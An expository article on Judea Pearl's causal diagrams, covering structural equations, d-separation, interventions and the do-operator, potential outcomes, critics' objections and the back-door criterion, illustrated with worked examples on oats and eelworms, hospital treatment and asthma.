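# Pearl's causal diagrams: reasoning about causes, interventions and necessity in empirical research

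## What a causal diagram asserts

A causal diagram is a graph in which each point stands for a variable and each arrow for a direct causal influence of one variable on another. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Epidemiologists, economists and other researchers use these diagrams to work out whether a set of data could answer a question about cause and effect, and what assumptions that would require. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the method's present form. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) introduced it to statisticians with a farming problem that Pearl credited to the statistician William Cochran.

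Eelworms in the soil damage oats. Fumigating the soil kills eelworms, but the fumigant may also help or harm the oats directly, and an investigator wants to know the fumigant's total effect on the yield. A randomised trial would be the obvious way to find out, but the farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate. Their choice depends on how many eelworms they had last year, which nobody recorded. If they treat their worst plots, the treated plots may well yield less than the untreated ones even though the fumigant works, and collecting data on more plots would not correct this. The investigator has laboratory counts of this year's eelworms at three points in the season. Pearl's diagram for the problem has seven variables.

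| Variable | Arrows come into it from |
|---|---|
| Last year's eelworms (unmeasured) | nothing in the diagram |
| Birds and other predators (unmeasured) | last year's eelworms |
| Fumigation | last year's eelworms |
| Eelworms before treatment | last year's eelworms |
| Eelworms after treatment | fumigation; eelworms before treatment |
| Eelworms at the end of the season | eelworms after treatment; predators |
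| Oat yield | fumigation; eelworms after treatment; eelworms at the end of the season |

Seven variables make 21 pairs, and only ten of the pairs have an arrow. The investigator makes her stronger claims by leaving arrows out of the other eleven. An arrow from fumigation to yield allows the effect to be large or small, good or bad, or even zero, whereas a missing arrow means that the direct effect is exactly zero. By omitting an arrow from the eelworms before treatment to the yield, she claims that those worms hurt the oats only through the worms still present later. She omits one from fumigation to the eelworms at the end of the season because she believes that the fumigant wears off too quickly to affect how the survivors multiply. She also omits one from fumigation to the birds, which an ornithologist might dispute. Pearl calls these omissions "negative causal assertions".

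The diagram also leaves out hidden shared causes, and these omissions matter just as much. From the diagram as drawn, Pearl derived a formula for the total effect of fumigation that uses only the five measured variables. If something unmeasured, perhaps damp soil, affected both the yield and the eelworms at the end of the season, no formula using only those variables would give the total effect. If the damp soil instead affected the yield and the eelworms just after treatment, the original formula would still hold. In the paper, Pearl asked what follows if these claims about worms and birds are true, not whether they are. How anyone could check them is discussed later, under "What justifies the arrows".

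### Structural equations

To give the arrows an exact meaning, Pearl attaches a structural equation to each variable: a rule that fixes the variable's value from its direct causes and a disturbance. The disturbance is everything outside the diagram that affects that one variable. Take a cut-down version of the farm with last year's eelworms W, fumigation X and yield Y, and with arrows from W to X, from W to Y and from X to Y. The equations are:

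W = f_W(ε_W)

X = f_X(W, ε_X)

Y = f_Y(W, X, ε_Y)

Here ε_X might include the price of fumigant that week and ε_Y the rainfall. The functions and the distributions of the disturbances can take any form, but Pearl requires the disturbances to be independent of one another. If rich farmers buy both more fumigant and better seed, then wealth affects both X and Y, so it must be represented in the diagram as its own unmeasured variable rather than included in the disturbances.

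In these equations, the variables on the right of the equals sign determine the variable on the left. Y = 2X and X = Y/2 are equivalent in algebra, but as structural equations the first means that the fumigant determines the harvest, and the second means that the harvest determines how much fumigant the farmer applied months before. The function f_Y gives the yield a plot would have for any values of W and X, including values that never occurred, and however those values came about. This makes it possible to calculate the result of an intervention (see "What it means to set a variable").

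The equations also make it easier to see why the missing arrows carry the weight. With all three arrows present, the diagram implies that the joint distribution factors as

P(w, x, y) = P(w) P(x | w) P(y | w, x),

which holds for any three variables whatsoever, by the definition of conditional probability. No table of data could conflict with it. Now delete the arrow from W to Y. The third equation becomes Y = f_Y(X, ε_Y), the last factor shrinks to P(y | x), and the investigator has made a prediction: among plots with the same treatment, last year's eelworms have no association with the yield. Data could contradict that.

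Philip Dawid, a statistician whose comments the journal printed with Pearl's paper, preferred to use the conditional distributions without the functions. The distributions are far easier to estimate and are enough to predict what an intervention would do. Pearl kept the functions because he found them a more natural way to think about how data arise, and because they help answer questions about what caused a particular outcome. Dawid agreed that distributions alone are not enough for those questions.

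### Earlier diagrams and equations

The geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing diagrams of this sort by 1920. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) describes Wright's study of coat colour in guinea pigs, in which he asked how much of the variation came from heredity and how much from the environment that litter-mates share. Wright put a number, the path coefficient, on each arrow. The squares of the coefficients on the arrows into a variable add up to one, so h² + e² + d² = 1 for heredity, environment and irregularities of development. The correlation between two animals is the sum, over the paths that connect them, of the product of the coefficients along each path. Mendel's laws supplied some of the coefficients, and Wright could solve for the rest using measured correlations. In a randomly mating stock, heredity accounted for 42.2 per cent of the variation and development for 57.5 per cent,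 which leaves almost nothing for the shared environment. These calculations assumed that effects are linear and additive.

Henry Niles, a follower of the statistician Karl Pearson, attacked Wright's method in 1922. Pearson had wanted correlation to replace causation in science, and Niles saw no real difference between the two. When he redrew Wright's diagrams to produce absurd results, he left off the arrowheads. His better objection was that every cause has causes, so a diagram that included all the important ones would have to cover the whole universe. Wright replied only that isolating a small system works in practice. Dong points out that a proper answer came much later, with the requirement that the disturbances be independent. An investigator may stop tracing causes backwards once whatever remains outside the diagram affects its variables independently.

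Economists came to the same ideas through equations. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, gives the main credit to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist. The paper considered pairs of equations such as y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂. (These form a feedback loop, which causal diagrams in the present sense exclude.) The coefficient a differs from the slope in a regression of y on x, because anything that pushes y up through ε₁ also pushes x up through the second equation. If a and b are both 0.5 and the disturbances are independent with equal variance, the regression slope is 0.8. In Haavelmo's view, a describes what would happen to y in an experiment where a government took control of x. To work out the effects of such a policy, he changed the equation for the controlled variable and kept the others.

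Robert Strotz and Herman Wold went further and deleted that equation. Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, wanted to interpret coefficients causally in systems with mutual dependence. They treated these systems as approximations to one-directional causal chains or as descriptions of the chains' equilibrium. Pearl adopted the deletion but did not require the equations to be linear. He also acknowledged a debt to Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, whose 1993 book had given a graphical account of manipulation.

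### Chains, forks and colliders

Without the assumption of linearity, there are no coefficients to multiply, but the arrows still determine which variables can be associated. A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path can transmit an association depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along it.

In a chain, such as fumigation → eelworms after treatment → eelworms at the end of the season, the first and last variables are associated. The association disappears if the investigator holds the middle variable fixed by comparing only plots with the same eelworm count after treatment. In a fork, one variable influences two others, which makes those two associated. For example, last year's eelworms influence both the farmers' decision to fumigate and this year's birds, so fumigated plots may have more birds than other plots even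 if the fumigant has no effect on birds. This association also disappears among plots with the same eelworm count last year.

A collider is a variable at which two arrows on a path meet head to head. The number of eelworms at the end of the season is a collider because the number left after treatment and the number of predators both affect it. This path carries no association by itself, but holding the end-of-season count fixed creates one, whereas holding any other kind of variable on a path fixed blocks association. If two plots end the season with equal numbers of eelworms and one had far more after treatment, that plot probably had more predators.

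Suppose two diseases are independent, each affects one person in ten, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. Of 1,000 people, 10 have both diseases, 90 have only the first, 90 have only the second and 810 have neither, so the hospital admits 190. Among the 100 patients with the second disease, 10 also have the first, the same proportion as in the general population. Among the 90 patients without the second disease, all have the first, since otherwise they would not have been admitted. A doctor who saw only inpatients would conclude that the second disease strongly protects against the first.

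The result also holds under a looser admission rule. If the hospital also admits a tenth of the people who have neither disease, that adds 81 patients, and the probability of the first disease among patients without the second falls from 1 to 90/171, or about 0.53. This is still more than five times the figure for patients who have the second disease. The same spurious protection appears if the investigator selects on a consequence of admission, such as receiving a follow-up letter that the hospital sends to a random half of its patients. Greenland and Pearl (2017) describe the general phenomenon in *Causal Diagrams*. Epidemiologists call it selection bias or Berksonian bias, after its discoverer Joseph Berkson. In their comment on the 1995 paper, Stephen Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes reported that many statistically trained people deny the equivalent fact about a simple linear equation until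 they do the calculation.

Wright's rule for tracing the paths that contribute to a correlation already excluded paths through colliders. A path may go back along the arrows and then forward, but never forward and then back, because it would then pass through a collider. The rule makes no sense on a diagram without arrowheads, which is where Niles made his mistake.

The general test, which covers whatever the investigator chooses to hold fixed, goes by the name of d-separation. A set of variables S blocks a path if either of these is true:

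- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in S.

If S blocks every path between two variables, then S d-separates them, and they are independent conditional on S. This holds whatever the functions in the structural equations are.

Take the missing arrow from the eelworms before treatment to the yield, and let S contain fumigation and the two later eelworm counts. Most of the paths are easy. The one through the eelworms after treatment is a chain with its middle held fixed, and the one that runs back to last year's eelworms and then through the farmers' decision stops at fumigation. One path needs more care:

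eelworms before treatment ← last year's eelworms → predators → eelworms at the end of the season ← eelworms after treatment → yield

The count at the end of the season is a collider here, and holding it fixed opens the path at that point. But the path also goes through the eelworms after treatment, which are the middle of a fork and are in S, so S blocks it there. S blocks every other path too. The investigator's claim about the biology of oats therefore implies a prediction about five columns of measured data, which is that the first count should have no further association with the yield given the treatment and the two later counts. According to Greenland and Pearl, the same reasoning applies to any variable in a causal diagram, because a variable's direct causes always separate it from everything it does not affect.

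An open path allows an association but does not guarantee one, because the associations along two paths may cancel out. If the fumigant poisoned the oats exactly as much as it protected them from worms, fumigation could affect the yield by two routes and still have no total effect on it. Researchers who infer arrows from independencies have to assume that such coincidences do not occur, an assumption known as faithfulness.

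### Size, sign and interaction

An arrow means only that one variable may directly affect another. The diagram is the same whether fumigation increases the oat yield or ruins the crop. It is also the same whether the effect is uniform or depends on another variable, which Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin objected to in their comment on Pearl's paper. They imagined a treatment that does nothing for healthy people but affects the final health of sick people. This is easy to express in the language of potential outcomes, which Rubin had developed and which names the value an outcome would take under each treatment. A causal diagram has arrows from treatment and initial health to final health, but it doesn't show that the treatment affects only people who are sick.

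Pearl answered that every abstraction leaves details to be filled in elsewhere, and that the structural equations behind the arrows can hold this one. They can do so if f_Y returns the same value for treated and untreated people whenever initial health is good. He added that the omission is safe because a graph always shows every dependence the modeller believes in, so she can't infer an independence from it that she did not intend.

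This seems right, but Imbens and Rubin had a point about usefulness. The d-separation test uses only the arrows, so it cannot take into account that the treatment has no effect in healthy people. An investigator who remembered this could use it to check her diagram. If treated and untreated healthy people had different outcomes, the treatment could not be the reason, and she would have evidence of a shared cause missing from the diagram.

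### Same dependencies, different causes

A causal diagram asserts more than the list of independencies it implies. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct influence on another, which is a different claim from conditional independence even where it implies one. In their comment, David Cox and Nanny Wermuth came close to treating the list as the diagram's whole content when they described Pearl's subject matter as "a system of dependencies" that a graph with arrows and no loops can represent. Statisticians already used such graphs purely as a compact record of which variables are independent given which others. Pearl replied that his results hold for graphs of causal processes, of which the statistical dependencies are only a "surface phenomenon", and do not generally hold for graphs that only record independencies.

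A small example bears him out. Suppose a survey asks people whether they exercised on a given day, whether they were in a good mood and whether they slept well, and consider two diagrams:

exercise → mood → sleep

exercise ← mood → sleep

In the chain, exercise lifts people's mood, and a good mood helps them sleep. In the fork, a good mood leads people to exercise and also helps them sleep, but exercise itself has no effect on sleep. The d-separation test shows that, in both diagrams, exercise and sleep may be associated but are independent once mood is held fixed. Neither diagram implies any other independence.

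The chain and the fork can also give every combination of answers the same probability. Suppose that in the chain, half of all people exercise, mood agrees with exercise (good if they did, bad if they didn't) with probability 0.8, and sleep agrees with mood with probability 0.8. In the fork, suppose half of all people are in a good mood, and exercise and sleep each agree with mood with probability 0.8. Under both diagrams, 68 per cent of those who exercised slept well (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), against 32 per cent of those who did not. But if a doctor got everyone to exercise, the share who sleep well would rise from 50 to 68 per cent if the chain is correct, and stay at 50 per cent if the fork is.

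Survey data can rule out some diagrams. Exercise → mood ← sleep, in which mood is a collider, implies that exercise and sleep are unassociated, which the survey data would contradict. But no number of completed surveys can distinguish the chain from the fork. Pearl concedes that, for causal models in general, a rival model can pass all the same statistical tests and support contradictory conclusions, and that only a small part of what a model assumes can be checked against the data. To that extent, Cox and Wermuth's caution was reasonable. The direction of the arrow between exercise and mood has to come from outside the survey answers, for instance from a diary in which people noted their mood before they decided whether to go for a run.

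## What it means to set a variable

When the doctor gets everyone to exercise, people's moods no longer determine whether they exercise, because the doctor does. Pearl's definition of an intervention makes the same change to the structural equations. To set X to x, an investigator deletes the equation for X, writes the constant x wherever X appears in the other equations, and leaves those equations and all the disturbances alone. The distribution of Y in the altered model is the causal effect of X on Y, P(y | do(x)). (In 1995 Pearl wrote set(x), or x with a check mark over it.)

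This is why getting everyone to exercise improved sleep in the chain, where the equation for mood includes exercise and the equation for sleep includes mood. Doing so did not change mood or sleep in the fork, because exercise is in neither equation there.

On the diagram, deleting X's equation removes every arrow into X and keeps the arrows out of it, so an intervention can affect only variables downstream of X. Observing X can also provide evidence about variables upstream of it. Suppose farmers mostly fumigate their worst plots. An investigator who learns that a farmer fumigated a plot should raise her estimate of how many eelworms it had last year, but she learns nothing about last year by fumigating the plot herself.

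### The distribution after an intervention

Suppose a hospital's patients are either severely or mildly ill. Severity Z influences both treatment X and recovery Y, and treatment also influences recovery. While the doctors decide whom to treat, the joint distribution is

P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z, x).

Now someone sets the treatment to x. The altered model still has independent disturbances and no loops, so its distribution still factors into one term for each variable. The equations for severity and recovery are the same as before, so P(z) and P(y | z, x) carry over. Treatment no longer has any direct causes and takes the value x with certainty, so its term equals 1. That leaves

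P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) P(y | z, x),

and summing over severity gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | z, x).

The same steps work for any causal diagram. We write the joint distribution as a product of each variable's probability given its direct causes, drop the factor P(x | direct causes of X), and substitute x for X in the factors that remain. Any combination in which X has another value gets probability zero. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls this the truncated factorization and notes that it requires no assumption about the form of the equations. It also follows from a formula that the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986.

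Suppose half the patients are severe, and the doctors treat 80 per cent of the severe patients and 20 per cent of the mild ones. Severe patients recover with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.4 if not. Mild patients recover with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.8 if not. Among 1,000 patients the expected numbers are:

| | Treated | Of whom recover | Untreated | Of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
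| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 290 | 500 | 360 |

The treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups, yet only 58 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 72 per cent of untreated patients. The formula gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 if the hospital treated everyone, and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60 if it treated nobody.

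Dropping a factor is the same as dividing by it, which makes it easier to see how the two answers differ. A statistician finds the recovery rate among treated patients by dividing by P(x), which is 0.5 for everyone. She finds the rate under do(x) by dividing by P(x | z), which is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones. The 200 severe patients who recovered with treatment then count as 250, and the 90 mild ones count as 450, for a total of 700 out of 1,000. Each treated mild patient represents five mild patients because the doctors treated only one in five. If they had treated no mild patients, the data would not show how such patients respond to treatment, and the formula would fail.

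Measuring X's direct causes and averaging over them in this way is enough, however complicated the diagram. The oat farm's investigator can't do this because nobody recorded last year's eelworm count, which is the direct cause of fumigation.

### Potential outcomes

The altered equations also determine the outcome for each patient. The potential outcome Y(x) is the value Y would take in a given unit, here a patient, if X were set to x. In his reply to the 1995 comments, Pearl equated a unit with a particular set of values for the disturbances. Y(x) is then the solution for Y when the disturbances have those values and the equation for X is replaced by X = x.

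To calculate a potential outcome Y(x), we need a specific recovery equation. Suppose ε_Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a patient recovers if ε_Y is below the recovery probability for that patient's severity and treatment. For severe patients, this probability is 0.5 with treatment and 0.4 without it, so a severe patient with ε_Y = 0.45 recovers only if treated, while one with ε_Y = 0.2 recovers either way. The proportion of the population with Y(x) = y is P(y | do(x)), so 70 per cent of patients would recover with treatment and 60 per cent would recover without it.

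If a patient actually received x, then Y(x) equals the outcome that occurred. This property, called consistency, is an assumption in Rubin's framework, which starts from potential outcomes, but a theorem in Pearl's, because replacing an equation with the value it already produced changes nothing. Writing Y(x) also assumes that one patient's outcome does not depend on who else receives treatment, which would be wrong for a vaccine against an infectious disease.

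Potential outcomes help explain why the hospital comparison is misleading. Four fifths of the treated patients are severe, so without treatment 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 48 per cent of them would have recovered. Treatment raised that to 58 per cent. The untreated patients recovered at a rate of 72 per cent, but most of them were mild, so their rate is a poor estimate of how the treated patients would have fared without treatment.

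The data do not determine the answers for individual patients, though. With the recovery equation above, treatment makes the difference for 10 per cent of patients and harms none. Suppose instead that each patient has two independent disturbances, one that matters only with treatment and one that matters only without it. The recovery probabilities in each group can be the same, but now 24 per cent of patients recover only if treated and 14 per cent recover only if untreated. Even a perfect randomised trial would give recovery rates of 70 per cent with treatment and 60 per cent without it under both versions, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated.

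### One mechanism at a time

All these calculations assume that an intervention changes only the mechanism that normally determines X and leaves every other function and disturbance as it was. Most of the objections to do(x) in the comments on the 1995 paper were to this assumption.

The statistician David Freedman called it "a tall order" to suppose that a person's income would have followed the same equation, with the same disturbance, if someone had set that person's education. Nobody manipulates anything in an observational study, so he wondered how anyone could test this premise. Pearl replied that the premise is true by definition for the hypothetical intervention do(x), but becomes an assumption when someone uses the result to predict the effect of a practical method of fixing X. If every known method has side effects, the investigator should add them to the model as further interventions.

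This succeeds as a defence of the definition, but Freedman was asking about evidence. Suppose that treating every patient overstretched the nurses and lowered everyone's chance of recovery by five percentage points. The recovery rate would then be 65 per cent, the same as the hospital's current rate (290 + 360 out of 1,000). The figure of 70 per cent would still be correct for do(x), but a manager who relied on it would have spent the money without improving the recovery rate, and she could not have predicted this from the hospital's existing records.

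The statistician Paul Rosenbaum called the definition "an enormous web of assumptions" and saw no reason to believe that real changes in treatment or policy have the same effects as deleting equations. Pearl answered that scientists since Galileo have expected the predictions of mathematics to hold in reality. That answer seems too quick, because physicists also use experiments to find out which of their equations still hold after which changes.

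The philosopher Nancy Cartwright later objected that policies usually change many things at once, some of them unforeseen. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl gives two answers. The first is that an investigator can evaluate a compound intervention if the model describes all its parts. The second is that the effect of an ideal intervention may be worth knowing even if nobody can carry it out. For example, the result of an experiment on cigarette advertising would depend on how susceptible that population was to advertisements. The effect of smoking itself on cancer is a more stable biological fact, and a government elsewhere could combine it with local knowledge of how a tax or a school campaign changes smoking. The second answer is a good reason to care about hypothetical interventions, but the first does not help with unforeseen changes.

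This definition also risks being circular, because deciding whether an action changes only X's mechanism requires already knowing a good deal about what causes what. Heckerman's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* makes this objection and proposes defining causes from a decision maker's choices instead. The circularity is tolerable for an investigator who already has a causal diagram and wants a prediction from it, but we cannot use do(x) to explain causation to someone who starts with no causal notions.

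### Blood pressure and birds

Cox and Wermuth asked what it would mean to set diastolic blood pressure, the lowest pressure between heartbeats. Presumably one would also have to set systolic pressure, the peak, and perhaps many biochemical variables whose causal relation to blood pressure is unclear. Part of the difficulty is again that interventions have side effects. If a drug lowers both pressures through separate mechanisms, the investigator can delete two equations and drop two factors from the product.

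Cases without separate mechanisms are harder. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) gives the example of an object's colour and its exact shade. Nobody can change whether something is red while leaving its shade alone, even in imagination, so a diagram with an arrow from colour to shade violates the requirement that each variable can be set separately. The same problem can arise with blood pressure. Pulse pressure is systolic pressure minus diastolic pressure, so no one could set all three independently in a diagram that included them, because any two determine the third.

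Pearl later replied that doctors routinely measure blood pressure and discuss its effects without specifying how they would change it. That is true, but it does not establish that diastolic pressure has its own mechanism. Cox and Wermuth's objection is valid as a limit on which variables can go into a causal diagram together.

Glenn Shafer, who works on the foundations of probability, used the oat farm to argue that anyone who tried to do something about the birds would fail to fix their number at a chosen level, and might affect the crop in other ways. He proposed describing causation as steps in how events unfold in nature, only some of which people can intervene in.

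The imprecision is easy to accommodate. Pearl suggested in the 1995 paper that a policy might set X with a certain probability, which could depend on other variables. The investigator then replaces the factor P(x | direct causes of X) with the probabilities the policy would produce, instead of dropping it. If a new guideline led the hospital to treat 90 per cent of severe patients and 50 per cent of mild ones, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.67. The other effects on the crop are harder to accommodate. A net that keeps birds off also shades the oats, and the investigator would have to know this to draw the net as a variable with its own arrow to the yield.

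Pearl's main answer to Shafer was that an intervention need not be carried out by a human. Anyone who understands gravity can work out what would happen to the tides if the moon slowed down. Pearl seems right about the meaning of do(x), as the birds illustrate. The formula for the effect of fumigation doesn't involve setting the number of birds. They are in the diagram because they influence the eelworms, and that claim makes sense whether or not a farmer can control them.

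### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Age and sex are harder cases, because it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on them, even hypothetically. Freedman asked how much Harriet would have earned if she had been Harry and gone to college, and noted that some people consider such a question beside the point. Robins objected that Pearl's equations treat every variable as one that could be set, and offered a weaker model in which only the treatments of interest have to be manipulable.

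Pearl replied that people readily say things like "if you were younger". If nothing in the model influences age, there is no equation to delete, and P(y | do(x)) is P(y | x). He added that in employment discrimination, the important cause is what the employer believes about the applicant's sex, which an experimenter can change.

The reply about employers works well, though it changes the question. The reply about age is weaker. In a single-year survey, 70-year-olds and 30-year-olds also belong to different generations, so a difference between them might come from growing older or from having been born earlier. The formula P(y | x) gives a number but doesn't specify which imagined change it describes. Robins's objection seems to succeed. In the hospital example, the calculation requires that someone could change who gets treated, but it uses severity only to group the patients, so nobody has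 to imagine making a mild case severe.

Epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the effect of body mass index on mortality is not well defined, because a person could reach the same index through diet or exercise and have a different risk of dying in each case. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl answers that do(obesity) refers to a minimal change that leaves diet and exercise alone, as if body fat were altered directly and the organs responded as they always do. The effect of a particular diet is a separate quantity, which the same model can define.

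Pearl also concedes that body mass index is a crude stand-in for obesity, which consists of many bodily characteristics. This concession weakens his argument more than he suggests. A muscular person and a fat person can have the same index, so setting the index to 30 does not specify the bodily state that the organs respond to. Pearl himself says that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", has a range of consequences unless one adds further assumptions. Hernán and Taubman are therefore right about body mass index, though Pearl's reply holds for a full description of body fat.

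Knowing the effect of a variable that nobody can set directly can be useful for predicting the effects of actions that change it. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of cholesterol and life expectancy. In a linear model, if a diet changes cholesterol by *a* units and each unit of cholesterol changes life expectancy by *b* years, then the diet changes life expectancy by *ab* years, provided it acts only through cholesterol. If *b* is zero, no such diet will lengthen anyone's life, and there is no point in developing a better one. Some diagrams also allow an indirect test, in which investigators randomise the diet and compare the result with the model's prediction. A failed prediction would refute the model, but a successful one would support the claim about cholesterol only together with the model's other assumptions.

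*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), however, sides with those who restrict causal effects to manipulable variables, arguing that people who want to make a test fairer need causes they can act on.

The most developed recent version of the dispute concerns race. As in Pearl's reply about employers, many studies of discrimination vary the race that a decision-maker sees in a file. Critics such as Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to holding everything else in the file equal. They argue that a racial category consists partly of the traits society associates with it, so a comparison that removes those traits cannot measure the effect of race. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that holding all else equal is a choice about which question to ask, and that credible causal inference does not require it.

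In Leavitt's example, a prosecutor reads files on a Black and a White arrestee. A researcher could place both arrests in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Or she could let the place vary with race as it does in the city, so that the White arrestee is more often from somewhere like the Upper East Side. Both approaches compare the responses the same prosecutor would give to two possible files, and one randomised experiment can estimate both comparisons. The choice affects the result. In Leavitt's reanalysis of another experiment, Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but showed no detectable preference when those traits were held equal.

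This is persuasive for files, because the researcher says exactly what she would change in them. It also fits Pearl's framework, since each comparison is a different joint intervention on the file's contents. Harriet's question is still open because it concerns her whole life, and no one has specified which parts of that life would change along with her sex.

### Interventions as extra nodes

Dawid's alternative represents the intervention as a separate node in the diagram. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) sets out this approach in full, though Pearl had used such nodes in 1993. In the hospital example, the added node F has a single arrow, which points to treatment. F has three settings: treat, do not treat, and idle, meaning the doctors decide as usual. F has no probability distribution because it represents a choice that the decision maker is free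 to make.

The diagram has no arrow from F to severity, so the mix of severe and mild patients is the same in all three settings. It has none from F to recovery either, so patients of a given severity who receive a given treatment recover at the same rate whoever chose it. These two claims are enough to derive the formula:

P(y | F = x) = Σ_z P(z | F = x) P(y | z, x, F = x) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | z, x).

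The answers are again 0.70 and 0.60, and the derivation uses no structural functions or potential outcomes. The rules for paths also apply to the new node, F. Treatment is a collider between F and severity, so F and recovery are associated among treated patients. Among patients the doctors chose to treat, 58 per cent recover, compared with 70 per cent when the decision maker has everyone treated.

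Dawid's version has the practical advantage of making the one-mechanism premise visible. If treating everyone would overstretch the nurses, the investigator draws an arrow from F to recovery, and the derivation is no longer valid. Pearl's diagrams have the same content as diagrams with an F node attached to every variable, but they omit the nodes, so, as Dawid complains, they look exactly like graphs that only record independencies. Dawid's nodes also answer Robins's objection, because the investigator can attach them only to the variables she means to set and leave age and sex without one.

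Dawid is also more explicit about what would justify the missing arrow from F to recovery. He distinguishes the treatment the doctors would have chosen for a patient from the treatment the patient actually receives. Suppose the hospital treats everyone. Leaving out the arrow requires that, among equally severe patients, those the doctors would have chosen to treat recover at the same rate as the others. If the doctors also consider frailty, which affects recovery, this will be false, and adjusting for severity alone will not be enough.

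Dawid regards potential outcomes as an unnecessary complication for such decisions. When a doctor considers how a new patient would fare with and without treatment, neither possibility contradicts a fact, because neither has happened yet. Dawid therefore calls the two distributions hypothetical and reserves "counterfactual" for cases already settled. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl defends counterfactuals as tools, comparing them to complex numbers, which do not count or measure anything in the ordinary sense but make some results about real quantities much easier to derive. People accept such tools as long as the results can be tested.

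Both positions seem tenable for predicting the effects of interventions. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) describes the two frameworks as compatible in many respects. The two versions of the recovery equation above implied different numbers of patients harmed by the treatment, but the same recovery rates under do(x). A doctor deciding whether to treat the next patient could therefore ignore the difference, but a lawyer who wants to know whether the treatment harmed a particular patient could not.

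## Confounding and the choice of variables to adjust for

An investigator who cannot measure all the direct causes of X, as on the oat farm, needs to know whether adjusting for variables she did measure would be enough, and if so, which ones.

### Identification and estimation

A causal effect is identifiable if the diagram and the distribution of the measured variables together determine its value. Pearl requires this to hold for every distribution that fits the diagram and gives each combination of values a positive probability. An effect can be proved not identifiable by finding two sets of structural equations that fit the diagram and give the same distribution of the measured variables, but different values for the effect.

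Suppose the hospital in the previous section had not recorded severity. Its records would show only that 58 per cent of treated patients and 72 per cent of untreated patients recovered. These figures could come from the earlier equations, in which treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery by ten points. They could also come from equations in which severity has no effect on recovery and treatment lowers every patient's chance from 72 to 58 per cent. Both sets of equations fit the same diagram, because an arrow allows for an effect of zero. The hospital therefore could not learn whether the treatment helps or harms, however many such records it kept.

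Estimation is a separate problem, and more data does help with it. An investigator who has to adjust for ten yes-or-no variables must compare patients within 1,024 groups. If she has 1,000 patients spread evenly, most groups will contain one patient or none. She can avoid this problem by assuming the effects have a simple form, or by using the propensity score, which reduces the measured variables to a single number, the patient's probability of treatment given those variables. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced it in 1983. In the 2009 overview, Pearl stresses that propensity scores are only an efficient way to estimate an adjustment formula. If the formula contains the wrong variables, using propensity scores will not remove the bias.

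### The back-door criterion

A back-door path is a path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. A set of variables S satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if both of these are true:

- no variable in S is downstream of X;
- S blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

If S satisfies the criterion, the effect is identifiable and the adjustment formula gives it:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_s P(y | x, s) P(s).

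Back-door paths carry association that would exist even if X had no effect on anything, so S has to block them. The paths that follow the arrows from X to Y carry the effect of X on Y, and holding fixed a variable on one of these paths would remove part of the effect.

The proof uses each condition once. Let T stand for the direct causes of X. The previous section showed that P(y | do(x)) = Σ_t P(y | x, t) P(t). Splitting each group further by S gives

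P(y | do(x)) = Σ_t Σ_s P(y | x, t, s) P(s | x, t) P(t).

Because S contains nothing downstream of X, the direct causes of X, T, separate X from S, so P(s | x, t) equals P(s | t). Because S blocks every back-door path, T has no further association with Y once X and S are fixed, so P(y | x, t, s) equals P(y | x, s). T now appears only in Σ_t P(s | t) P(t), which equals P(s). This substitution leaves the adjustment formula, which does not contain T, so researchers don't need to measure T.

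In *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research*, Greenland, Pearl and Robins (1999) applied the criterion to an imagined study of whether antihistamines affect asthma in schoolchildren. In their diagram, air pollution and a child's sex both influence how reactive the child's airways are, and this reactivity influences both antihistamine use and asthma. Pollution also influences antihistamine use directly, and sex influences asthma directly. When the three researchers asked colleagues and students for the smallest sufficient set of variables to adjust for, the most common answer was reactivity alone, which is wrong.

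| Back-door path | Reactivity alone | Reactivity and pollution | Reactivity and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| antihistamines ← reactivity → asthma | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| antihistamines ← reactivity ← sex → asthma | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| antihistamines ← pollution → reactivity → asthma | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| antihistamines ← pollution → reactivity ← sex → asthma | open | blocked | blocked |

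Reactivity is a collider on the last path, so holding it fixed opens that path, which the investigator must block again by also adjusting for either pollution or sex. She would probably choose sex, which is already in the school's records, to save the cost of measuring the air. Adjusting for pollution and sex without reactivity would not be enough, because the first path would stay open. Pearl used a larger diagram with the same feature in 1995.

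Greenland and colleagues suspect that the wrong answer comes from experience with experiments, where controlling a variable means physically holding it constant. If a doctor could set every child's reactivity, the arrows into reactivity would disappear and there would be nothing left to adjust for. But comparing children who happen to have the same reactivity leaves those arrows in place.

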